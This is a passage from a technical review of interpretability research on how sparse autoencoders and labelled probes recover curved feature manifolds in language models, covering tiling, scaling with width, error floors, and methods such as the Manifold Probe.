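Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, and an SAE can reconstruct its input accurately in either. To tell them apart, Bhalla and colleagues counted the latents that were regularly active on each manifold and measured how widely the points that activated each latent were spread over it. SAEs with very few active latents split the manifolds among unrelated groups of latents. This was messier than ideal shattering because different manifolds also shared latents. SAEs with many active latents were in the dilution regime.

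### Why the best setting was near four

Bhalla and colleagues do not explain why the peak is at four active latents. One likely reason is that each sample contains four manifolds. An SAE with only three active latents cannot use a separate one for each manifold. If many more than four are active, the SAE can spread a manifold over redundant latents, so any two or three of them reconstruct less of it.

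Counting dimensions suggests a higher number, though. The manifolds have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so spanning four of them takes ten or eleven latents. In a separate test, the SAEs with roughly 8 to 16 active latents did give the clearest results. For this test, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents without using the true manifolds, by fitting a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together or to exclude each other. The resulting groups matched the true manifolds well, and rebuilding the data from one group at a time reproduced the shapes of all eight types. This worked even for SAEs outside the capture regime, so the geometry could still be recovered after tiling had spread it across latents.

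The peak at four is also only the best of the settings tried. These SAEs could not score perfectly on the circles, because the few latents a TopK SAE keeps are almost always positive, and two positive latents can't rebuild a circle centred on zero. The score is still useful for comparing SAEs.

The benchmark is in one respect easier than the problem it represents. The embedding dimensions add up to 126, less than the 128 available, so the manifolds are not in superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it. Although the random subspaces overlap, a linear readout could in principle separate all 48 manifolds exactly, which would be impossible with thousands of manifolds in the same space.

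### Features that shrink or vanish

SAEs can also fail on features that are plain directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed SAEs trained on activations like those of the toy network, where the features' directions form opposite pairs or polygons. The paper's simplified SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and has no bias or sparsity penalty. The paper proved that giving each feature a latent with exactly its own direction minimises the reconstruction error if the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features.

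Even this ideal SAE can return the wrong strengths. In one of their examples, a feature with strength 0.5 has a dimension to itself, and two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions along another. The opposing features nearly cancel, so the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0 respectively, making the weakest feature appear the strongest. In a second example, three features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 form a triangle like that of cat, happy and question, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

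In the opposing-pair example, the SAE rebuilds the activation perfectly, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the problem. Longer training would not help, because the toy network produces the same activation for strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 as for 0.2 and 0, and the SAE receives only that activation.

Cui and colleagues also proved that the SAE recovers the true features as their sparsity approaches 100%, when hardly any input contains more than one feature. In a simulation with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer features on average as sparsity rose, which is consistent with the theorem. But the theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive cosine, and at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this. The pentagon violates this condition, and a layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 8,192 features that meet it. The guarantee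 therefore covers only mild superposition, even when each input contains only one feature.

### Each SAE design assumes a geometry

Bhalla and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs on their benchmark, and other SAE designs fail on different data. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what each design assumes from where in activation space one of its latents can be active.

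In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. The same holds for a JumpReLU SAE, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero. A single latent of either kind can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active where its value is among the k largest, so its active region is cone-shaped. TopK can therefore tell concepts apart by angle, but it uses the same number of latents for every input, as if all concepts needed the same number of dimensions.

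Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters near zero and others farther out, so that no straight line could separate the inner ones from the rest. They scored latents with F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents scored poorly on both.

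Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the clusters' own dimensions ranging from 6 to 126. The TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. In Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark, embedding dimensions ranged from one to four, which suits TopK much better.

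Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both difficulties. Its latents correspond to learned points instead of directions, and each is active when the input is close to its point. SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. It also had the most selective latents in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in a vision model, DINOv2.

In these experiments, however, each input belonged to only one concept, and a design can fix the failures in one synthetic test by relying on a condition that holds only in that test. Bhalla and colleagues proved that SAEs based on points have trouble when concepts are added together. A point close to the activation for "Is it Tuesday?" represents Tuesday and the question together, so it is not on the circle of weekdays. In the earlier three-dimensional example, it would be about one unit away. Such an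 SAE can cover all the combinations of concepts, but it does not separate them into the manifolds that produced them. SpaDE also explained only about 62% of the variance in activations from Llama 3.1 8B, below the 85% that Bhalla and colleagues required of SAEs in their main analysis.

### Storing a sequence by size

SAEs of all these kinds are designed to find directions or points. In Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, small networks learned a code that fits neither. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running activation. They were trained to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. All of them reached an accuracy of at least 95%.

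The smallest networks used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred and recorded its position by size. With invented numbers, let token A have the direction (1, 0) and token B (0, 1), and let each position have a tenth of the scale of the one before. The sequence A, B, A becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The largest component gives the first token, A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), which gives B, and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which gives the final A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones. Ordinary probes that read all the tokens at once failed, but probes that removed each token before reading the next one succeeded.

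The researchers tested which code a network used by changing one or more tokens in its stored activation and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They tried three kinds of edit, each assuming a different code. The table gives the percentage of successful edits by the number of dimensions in the network.

| Code assumed by the edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
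| A separate subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A separate subspace for each pair of adjacent tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| One direction per token, with position given by size | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Only the onion code fit the two smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these networks had too few dimensions for any other code. Giving each token its own direction at each position would take about 300 directions in 64 dimensions, whereas the onion code needs 30. The stored activation is still a sum, so the claim that features add up still holds. But linear readout fails, and so does the idea that the position along a direction measures how strongly a feature is present.

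The large networks have separate subspaces for each position, yet edits based on the onion code also worked on them about 95% of the time. Csordás and colleagues think such edits can succeed by closely imitating how the large networks store tokens. So a successful edit does not prove that a network uses the code the edit was based on.

This is a narrow counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The onion code works only when a network retrieves items in a fixed order, and only the smallest networks relied on it exclusively. Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models may also have little space for the number of features they represent, but the researchers did not test whether transformers learn anything similar.

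### What synthetic data provides

These experiments rely on several things that researchers do not have when they study a large language model:

- A list of the true features. Elhage and colleagues could study superposition in detail because they had defined the features themselves. Without a list, a researcher who finds no latent for a concept can't easily tell whether the SAE missed it or the model never represented it.
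- Independent features. Bhalla and colleagues chose the four manifolds in each sample at random, so a strong link between two latents was good evidence that they belonged to the same manifold. In real text, latents for "Christmas" and "snow" may be active together just because the topics are related.
- A known sparsity. The benchmark had exactly four manifolds in every sample, which gave the researchers something to compare the number of active latents with. Elhage and colleagues listed the sparsity of features in real models as an open question. They guessed that some, such as those for little-known people, occur in fewer than one in a million tokens.
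- Comparable scales. Without rescaling, the large Swiss rolls would have taken up most of the SAE's capacity, and it would have treated the small circles as noise. Nobody can rescale a language model's manifolds one by one before finding them.
- A way to score the answer. The test for capture needs the true contribution of each manifold to each sample. When Cui and colleagues moved from synthetic data to Pythia-160M, a small language model, they had no true features to compare with. They had one language model summarise the texts that most strongly activated a latent, and tested whether another could use the summary to predict where else the latent would be active. A high score means that the latent is easy to describe, but an SAE could score well and still miss most of the model's features.

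## What happens as sparse autoencoders get wider

The SAEs in the synthetic benchmark had 512 latents for 48 manifolds. For large language models, researchers train SAEs with up to millions of latents, hoping that a wider SAE will find concepts that a narrower one missed. Manifolds could prevent this if an SAE can keep lowering its error by tiling a common manifold more finely, as in the shattering that Bhalla and colleagues observed. The added latents may then all go to common manifolds, such as the days of the week, and none to rarer concepts.

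### Dividing latents among features

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, modelled how a neural network of limited size divides its capacity among many separate tasks, some far more common than others. In 2025, three interpretability researchers adapted this model to SAEs, with latents in place of capacity and features in place of tasks. A feature in their version can be a direction or a manifold. They number the features from the most common to the rarest and assume two power laws:

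- The share of inputs that contain feature i, pᵢ, is proportional to i^−(1+α). A larger α means that frequencies fall faster down the list.
- When n latents serve one feature, the loss on that feature (its reconstruction error plus its sparsity penalty) is proportional to n^−β. A β of 0.05 means that doubling the latents lowers the loss by about 3%.

They also assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then the sum of each feature's loss weighted by its frequency, and the SAE divides its N latents among the features to minimize this sum.

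Giving feature i one more latent lowers the total loss by an amount proportional to pᵢ × nᵢ^−(1+β), where nᵢ is the number it already has. In the best division, this gain is the same for every feature, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. So nᵢ^(1+β) must be proportional to pᵢ, which gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

Somewhere down the list, a feature's share falls to a single latent. Call this feature number c. The SAE finds the features up to c and none of the rarer ones. Setting the share of feature c to 1 gives nᵢ = (c/i)^γ, and adding up the shares gives

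N = c^γ × (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + c^−γ).

If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows like c^(1−γ). This makes N proportional to c, so an SAE a hundred times as wide finds a hundred times as many features.

If β is below α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed value, however many terms it has. N then grows like c^γ, so the number of features found grows only like

N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

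With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE 100 times as wide finds only about 25 times as many features. By the same formula, at any large width, the most common feature takes up about a third of the latents and the ten most common take up about 70%. In the researchers' simulation of the slow regime, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, or one for every 33 latents.

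This is hard to detect from the loss. In the slow regime, the loss still falls smoothly, in proportion to N^−β, because the SAE keeps improving its reconstruction of common manifolds.

### How many latents one manifold can use

The slow regime depends on manifolds where the loss keeps falling as the SAE devotes thousands of latents to them. To see whether such manifolds exist, the three researchers trained SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. The loss did fall gradually on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from zero. On the higher-dimensional spheres, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off, and the measured β was roughly 0.05 for spheres of dimension six to eight.

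The result changed when the points also varied in their distance from zero, between 0.5 and 2 in one experiment. This variation stands for intensity, since a text can be slightly or strongly about something. For both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the loss levelled off once the SAE had about twice as many latents as the feature had dimensions, which would be four for a circle. Each axis probably needed two latents, one for its positive half and one for its negative half, because a latent's strength can't be negative.

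A likely reason is that each of these latents is active on one side of a flat boundary. On a hollow sphere, such a boundary can cut off a small cap, so a latent can be active for only the points in that cap. But if lengths vary from 0.5 to 2, a boundary close enough to zero to include a point of length 0.5 also includes points of length 2 that are up to 75° away, so the latent is no longer limited to one small region.

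This is the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds will take up most of a wide SAE's latents. If real features vary in intensity, as earlier work had observed, each needs only a limited number of latents, and the rest are free for new features. An eight-dimensional feature would use about 16 latents instead of thousands. Spending several latents on each feature makes the SAE less efficient, but an SAE a hundred times as wide could still find about a hundred times as many features. The few latents that serve each manifold would also come close to meeting Bhalla and colleagues' definition of capture, except that there would be twice as many latents as dimensions.

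But the toy manifolds were simpler than some manifolds in language models. The curve that represents years, for example, seems to ripple through many dimensions. Reconstructing it with a pair of latents for each dimension would keep many latents active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The researchers did not know how SAEs would treat such ripples.

### Looking for the problem in real SAEs

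Whether real SAEs are in the slow regime depends on α and β, and nobody has measured either directly. The three researchers looked for indirect evidence in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents of two SAEs by how often they were active and measured how fast the frequencies fell. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They wrote that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponded to one feature.

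That does not follow from their definition. Frequencies in the model fall as i^−(1+α), so slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 give α values of −0.43 and −0.26, respectively, but the model requires α to be positive. Taken literally, these slopes would put the SAEs in the harmless case, where α is below β.

But the slopes describe latent frequencies, while the model depends on feature frequencies. Tiling would make the two differ, because it splits a common feature's occurrences among many latents, each active less often than the feature itself. Feature frequencies could therefore fall more steeply than latent frequencies, by an unknown amount.

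The researchers also considered a second estimate of α, which they called highly speculative. If language models improve with size because they learn ever rarer features, the exponents of their scaling laws might equal α. Published exponents include 0.07 and 0.34. With a β of 0.05, an SAE a hundred times as wide would find about 92 times as many features if α is 0.07, and about 37 times as many if α is 0.34. So even if the slow regime applies, the shortfall could be small or severe.

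Finally, they compared the directions of the latents. If thousands of latents tile one low-dimensional manifold, many should have a neighbour pointing in nearly the same direction. In SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were closer than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined more closely, the nearest neighbour of each of these latents did not activate once in over 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing up a manifold. Many of the active latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wondered whether latents had begun to tile a manifold, and those that came too close together had then stopped activating.

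This check detects tiling better on curves than on high-dimensional manifolds. In eight dimensions, 240 directions can be arranged so that no two have a cosine above 0.5. Hundreds of latents could therefore tile an eight-dimensional sphere without any near-duplicates, and spheres of about this dimension were the ones on which SAEs could use so many latents.

In Inception-v1, an older vision model, a meaningful fraction of latents did have very close neighbours. These may have been copies of one another, which the sparsity penalty used there does little to prevent. The paper leaves open whether real SAEs are in the slow regime.

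### Surplus latents without curved features

Finding many latents for one concept would not prove that the concept is curved. Shi and colleagues give an example where the data are two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there are only two features to find. A randomly constructed SAE with 1,000 latents has a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best SAE with two. The training objective can therefore favour splitting even when the data contain no finer categories.

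*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes an ordinary SAE, trained on layer 10 of GPT-2 small, that had a cluster of 593 latents associated with a single direction. The activations vary more along this direction than along any other, mainly because the first token of every text has an extreme value there. A second SAE, trained to preserve the model's later computation, had only 2 latents in the same cluster. It reconstructed the direction poorly, but changing the activation along it after the first token made little difference to the model's output. The ordinary SAE had therefore used hundreds of latents to represent variation along a straight direction, most of which the model's later computation hardly depended on.

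The sparsity penalty can limit feature splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes SAEs trained on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three simple logic tasks. The widest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the estimated number of features levelled off as the SAEs got wider, but with a weight of 0.01 it kept growing. A weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether. In a language model, it is harder to tell whether a growing count comes from finding new features or from splitting existing ones more finely.

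### Error that width does not remove

Reconstruction error is much easier to measure than the number of features found. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers fitted a formula to the errors of SAEs trained on GPT-4. For SAEs with 50 active latents, it works out at

error = 1.68 × n^−0.18 + 0.19,

where n is the width. The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, but the second does not depend on width at all. At 16 million latents, this floor would account for about 70% of the predicted error. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor and also makes the first term fall faster. The researchers found that larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and that the error also fell more slowly with width.

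*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines the part of a model's activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the paper's fitted curve puts the unexplained share of the variance at 31% for an SAE with 16,000 latents and 22% for one with a million. The curve approaches 18.6% as SAEs get wider still.

They then tried to predict each error from the original activation with a linear map. If an SAE is missing some ordinary linear features, the map should recover part of their contribution. It predicted about half of the error. In the middle layers, this predictable part shrank as the SAEs got wider, as expected if wider SAEs were learning some of the missing features. With the number of active latents fixed, the part the map could not predict stayed roughly constant, even as width increased more than tenfold. Wider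 SAEs also had their largest errors on the same tokens as narrower ones.

Searching for better latent strengths for each activation reduced this remainder only slightly, so a poor encoder explained little of it. An SAE trained on the remainder also reconstructed it less well than an SAE trained on the predictable part reconstructed that part, and its latents were less interpretable. Engels and colleagues suggested that the remainder contains fewer undiscovered linear features than the predictable part. Leaving it out still worsened the language model's predictions about as much as leaving out an equal amount of the predictable error.

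Measurements from 2026 show how much a floor depends on the number of active latents. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an average of 32 active latents. The share of variance explained rose with width, by a little less at each doubling:

| Latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% |
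| 32,000 | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 72.0% |

The fitted formula levels off at 76.0% as width and data grow without limit. But a JumpReLU SAE with only 32,000 latents reached 76.3% with about 100 of them active at a time, so 76.0% is a limit on what SAEs with 32 active latents can explain, not on SAEs in general.

Wider SAEs also needed more varied training data. The narrowest came close to its best result with 20 to 40 million distinct activations, while the widest needed 160 to 320 million. Training repeatedly on the same activations can't reveal a feature that none of them contains. If a feature appears once in 100 million tokens, a random sample of 40 million has about a 67% chance of missing it. The allocation model omits this limit, which could make an SAE slow to find rare features even if it used no surplus latents for common ones.

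### Curvature as a possible cause of the floor

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested whether the shape of the activations explains why width helps more in some layers than in others. They analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and estimated the intrinsic dimension and curvature of each layer's cloud of activations. Their main measure of curvature is how much more of the variation falls outside the best-fitting flat patch in large neighbourhoods of the cloud than in small ones. In the 9B model, it alone accounted for 93% of the differences between layers in how fast error fell with width. It also predicted this rate better than layer depth did in blocks of layers left out of the fit.

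Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together in these models, so Zaher and colleagues varied them separately in 150 synthetic manifolds. Among those with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider, and curvature for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and dimension for 23%. SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly. The effect of dimension resembles that in Brill's model, where loss falls more slowly on manifolds of higher dimension.

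Zaher and colleagues explain the floor by noting that any sum of k latents lies in a flat subspace of at most k dimensions, while a curved surface of intrinsic dimension d can span as many as d + d(d+1)/2 dimensions, even counting only its simplest curvature. For a circle (d = 1), this gives 2. In the six Gemma layers where they could estimate a floor, the intrinsic dimension was about 15 to 26, which gives 135 to 377 dimensions, far more than the 50 active latents in their main comparison. The floors were higher in layers with higher curvature and dimension.

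The error could still approach zero as width grows without limit, because an SAE can use different latents in different regions. With enough latents, it can follow a curve as closely as one likes, even with only one active at a time. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that curvature may require more latents but does not by itself establish a permanent minimum error. In high dimensions this may hardly matter in practice, since halving the spacing between latents on a 15-dimensional surface takes about 33,000 times as many of them. Zaher and colleagues leave open what happens in the limit of infinite width.

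Zaher and colleagues also measured whole clouds of activations that mix many concepts, so we can't infer much about the manifold of any one concept from an intrinsic dimension of 15. Some of the flattening may come from training, because Google did not increase the training of the Gemma Scope SAEs in proportion to their width. At some of the largest widths, the error was higher than in narrower SAEs, and Zaher and colleagues excluded those points before estimating the floors.

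## Measuring one labelled concept at a time in large models

Researchers can start from a concept instead of training an SAE and hoping that the concept turns up in it. They collect inputs for which they know the concept's value, such as songs labelled with their release years. They record the model's activation for each input and fit a shape to the pairs of values and activations. Much of what researchers know about individual manifolds in large models comes from this method, including the curve for the number of characters in a line of text described in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026).

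Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used the design in an early study of space and time, which showed that linear probes could predict the coordinates of places, and the release dates of songs, films and books, from a language model's activations. But an ordinary probe has a fixed target, so it can show that the year is linearly readable but not which other properties of the year are. Such a probe can also fail on a concept that the model does represent, as the weekday circle showed.

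### The Manifold Probe

The Manifold Probe, which Modell introduced in 2026, does not fix the target in advance. It assumes a two-part version of the additive mixture of manifolds:

x = φ(z) + η(ξ).

Here z is the value of the labelled concept, such as 1975, and φ(z) is the corresponding point on its manifold. ξ is everything else in the text, and η(ξ) is what ξ contributes to the activation x. Modell also assumes that z and ξ are statistically independent.

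A manifold with embedding dimension d can be written as

φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + … + f_d(z)u_d,

where each u is a direction in activation space and each f is a function of z that gives the position along it. For the weekday circle, d is 2 and the functions are the cosine and sine of the day's angle. The probe has to find both the functions and the directions.

It finds the functions first. It searches for a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise

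Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)², summed over the labelled examples.

An ordinary probe would set f(z) = z and adjust only w and b. The Manifold Probe also adjusts f, so it finds the function of the year that a weighted sum of the activation predicts best. It requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 would give a perfect but useless fit. It also penalizes sharp bends in f and large weights. Each later function is the best one uncorrelated with all earlier ones. For given penalties, this search has an exact solution.

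The probe then finds each direction u by regressing the activations on the learned function. The weights w predict the function's value from the activations, while u is the direction in which the activations change as that value changes. Garg and colleagues drew the same distinction between a feature's probe and its direction.

The method relies on the independence assumption. Suppose a researcher averages the activations of all texts about 1975, then does the same for every other year. If the rest of the text is independent of the year, its average contribution is the same for every year, so the averages differ only in their position on the manifold. Modell proved that, under this assumption and with unlimited data, the two stages recover the manifold exactly.

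### Time and place in Llama 2 7B

Modell tried the probe on Meta's language model Llama 2 7B, using data Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. The filtered data covered 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Each input was a short string such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" or "Lake of the Ozarks", and Modell recorded the residual stream at the last token. Modell fitted the probe on half of the examples and tested it on the other half.

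For release dates, the most predictable function was very close to the year itself, so Gurnee and Tegmark's fixed target was nearly the best single choice. The Manifold Probe also found other functions of the year that the activations predicted. For places, its best function was more predictable than latitude or longitude, and three functions were much more predictable than the rest. In both datasets, predictability rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off.

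Many sets of functions can describe the same manifold, because rotating the directions changes the functions but not the shape. Modell chose a rotation in which each function is close to zero for most values. Five rotated time functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of the 32 rotated space functions each picked out a single state.

The separation is blurry. On test examples at layer 16, the five time functions had R² values of 0.34 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Some of the error could arise because the labels are true release dates. If Llama 2 has learned the wrong date for an obscure song, a probe that recovers that date perfectly will still miss the label.

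Modell also tested whether the model uses the manifold, with 1,400 works from the test set and a prompt that the model completes with a release year. At the last token of the title, Modell added

100 × φ̂(z)

to the residual stream, where φ̂(z) is the point for a target year on a three-dimensional version of the fitted manifold. The experiment covered 70 target years at each of 32 layers. An intervention counted as effective to the extent that the model gave a year within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work had come out, fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. It also varied a lot with the target year. Except when Modell steered towards the 1950s, the model completed the prompt with a year about as often as before.

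This is good evidence that the fitted directions influence the answer, but weaker evidence that the model uses the curve. By the paper's definitions, φ̂(z) estimates the year's normal contribution, so adding a hundred times as much moves the activation far from the manifold. The comparison was with unsteered runs, so moving along a straight "year" direction might have worked just as well.

### Scoring rival shapes for the same concept

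With the Manifold Probe, a researcher specifies that time is a line or location a plane, and the data determine how it bends. Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling, a method from Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead tests complete shapes against each other. The researcher describes each shape by the distance d it implies between any two values. On a circle of dates, for example, New Year's Eve and New Year's Day almost touch, while dates half a year apart are on opposite sides. The method then looks for a linear projection W, usually into three dimensions, that minimises

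Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)², summed over pairs of examples,

where yᵢ is the value for example i. A score called stress measures how far the projected distances are from the intended ones on held-out examples, and the shape with the lowest stress wins.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, including lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters. Their prompts described three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and ended with a cue for one of the names. They ran most tests on three models with two to three billion parameters, and some on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Dates fitted a circle best in nearly every model, and durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. But when the prompt asked which person was born in spring, the dates formed clusters instead of a circle at the prompt's last token.

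The researchers acknowledge that the logarithmic result may be an artefact, because they spaced the durations in their data logarithmically. Rival shapes also often had similar scores, and it took 500 rounds of resampling to establish a clear winner for each task. The researchers suggest that a model may have several valid geometries for one concept. A single rippled curve of the kind Karkada and colleagues predict could also produce near-ties, because the method does not fix the projection in advance, and some projections of such a curve look like a circle while others are close to a line.

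The fits are not just products of a flexible method. When the researchers shuffled the labels in one test on durations, the score (the negative logarithm of stress, so higher is better) fell from 2.2–2.6 to about 0.5. They also added noise to the activations of Llama 3.2 3B on the three tasks where accuracy was highest. Noise in the fitted subspace reduced accuracy even when that subspace had only two dimensions, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

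For the locations of cities around the world, a sphere scored higher than a flat map in all three smaller models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sphere scored 2.29 and the next-best candidate scored 2.12. Modell had treated the United States as a flat rectangle, which is a reasonable starting point for one country but not for the whole globe.

### Four questions about numbers

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models represent numbers on a helix. As a number increases, its representation moves along a straight direction while also going round in circles. A circle with a period of ten can track the last digit. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the same models, GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on two-digit addition and multiplication. They analysed the activation at the equals sign, using only problems that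 the model answered correctly.

They defined 108 concepts, such as the operands, their digits, the carries and the partial products, and asked four questions about each. In the table, a case is one concept in one task at one layer of one model. From the second row on, they counted each case once for each of three ways of preparing the activations.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe decode the concept? | Average activations vary more with the concept's value than with shuffled labels | 1,445 of 1,620 cases (89%) |
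| What shape does it have? | Compare six named shapes with a smooth cubic curve | A ribbon fits best in 1,208 of 1,457 cases, a torus in 230 |
| Does the shape belong to this concept? | Remove the directions of related concepts and see whether the evidence for the shape rises | 253 of 1,330 cases (19%) |
| Does the output depend on it? | Flatten the activation along the shape's directions and compare with random directions | About 42% of 1,330 cases |

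A ribbon here is a helix whose radius changes with the number. The simple helix is a special case, so the result refines Kantamneni and Tegmark's account. The named shapes came out best partly because the method compares only the shapes on its list, which included few alternatives.

The third and most original question is whether the structure a probe finds belongs to the labelled concept or to a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on the partial product 3 × 7 = 21. A probe for the last digit can therefore succeed by reading the partial product, and any circle it finds may belong to that product. When Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of the related concepts, the last digit failed the test in all 30 of its cases, as they had expected.

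The rule counts a shape as inherited if removing the related concepts lowers the evidence for it at all, even if the shape still fits well afterwards, so the result does not show that 81% of the shapes are illusory. The result also depends on which related concepts the researchers listed, and they had lists for only 46 of the 108 concepts. The shapes that passed the test affected the output no more often than the ones that failed (41% against 42%).

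The interventions support the idea that the shapes matter. Replacing everything in a probe's subspace with its mean lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Replacing only the directions that the shape occupies, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points. But just 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests, counting only shapes with the strongest grade of evidence.

### What labelled examples leave out

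Each of these methods needs labels, often many. Modell estimates that the Manifold Probe may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models, unless researchers first reduce the number of dimensions. The probe also needs each concept to have a space of possible values, which years and coordinates have but irony and legal responsibility do not obviously have. Labelled probing cannot find concepts that no researcher has thought of, so however many manifolds it confirms, it cannot show what share of the model's features they make up.

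The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy with real text. If the older works in a dataset were mostly books and the newer ones mostly songs, the average activation would shift with the year just because books and songs have different representations. The Manifold Probe would include that shift in the time manifold. More data with the same correlation would not help. Kumar and colleagues could list many of the related concepts because arithmetic specifies them, but nobody has such a list for a film's release date.

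Adding the representations of two concepts can also fail to give the representation of their combination. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that adding a curve for the mean of a distribution to a curve for its spread did not reproduce the model activations for combinations of the two.

A linear probe can predict a concept's value almost perfectly without identifying the direction that the model uses. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* gives an example from a small attention model trained to output the largest number seen so far. A linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² of 0.98, but the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the direction that the model used to compare numbers.

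A linear probe may succeed even when the network it reads from is untrained. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated artificial data from two coordinates and passed it through an untrained network. With about a hundred hidden units, a linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly. A wide enough random network computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth target.

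They suggest also running the reverse test, which predicts the activations from the known coordinates. In networks with 1,024 hidden units, the coordinates explained 99% of the variance in the activations after training with weight decay, but only about 20% without training. Pretrained vision models fell between these values. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a concept faithfully represented on a curve would also score low, which limits the test's usefulness for manifolds.

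Their objection is weaker for release dates than for concepts that are visible in the prompt. A random function of the words "Bohemian Rhapsody" is unlikely to give 1975 and also work for songs outside the training set, so Llama 2 must have learned something about dates. Numbers and weekdays appear in the prompt, so an untrained model would be a useful comparison for them.

### Geometry that also appears for random concepts

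A dispute about categories shows how easily a striking shape can come from the method of analysis. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived vectors for categories such as "animal" and "mammal". They predicted that the vector for a parent category is at right angles to the difference between child and parent:

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0.

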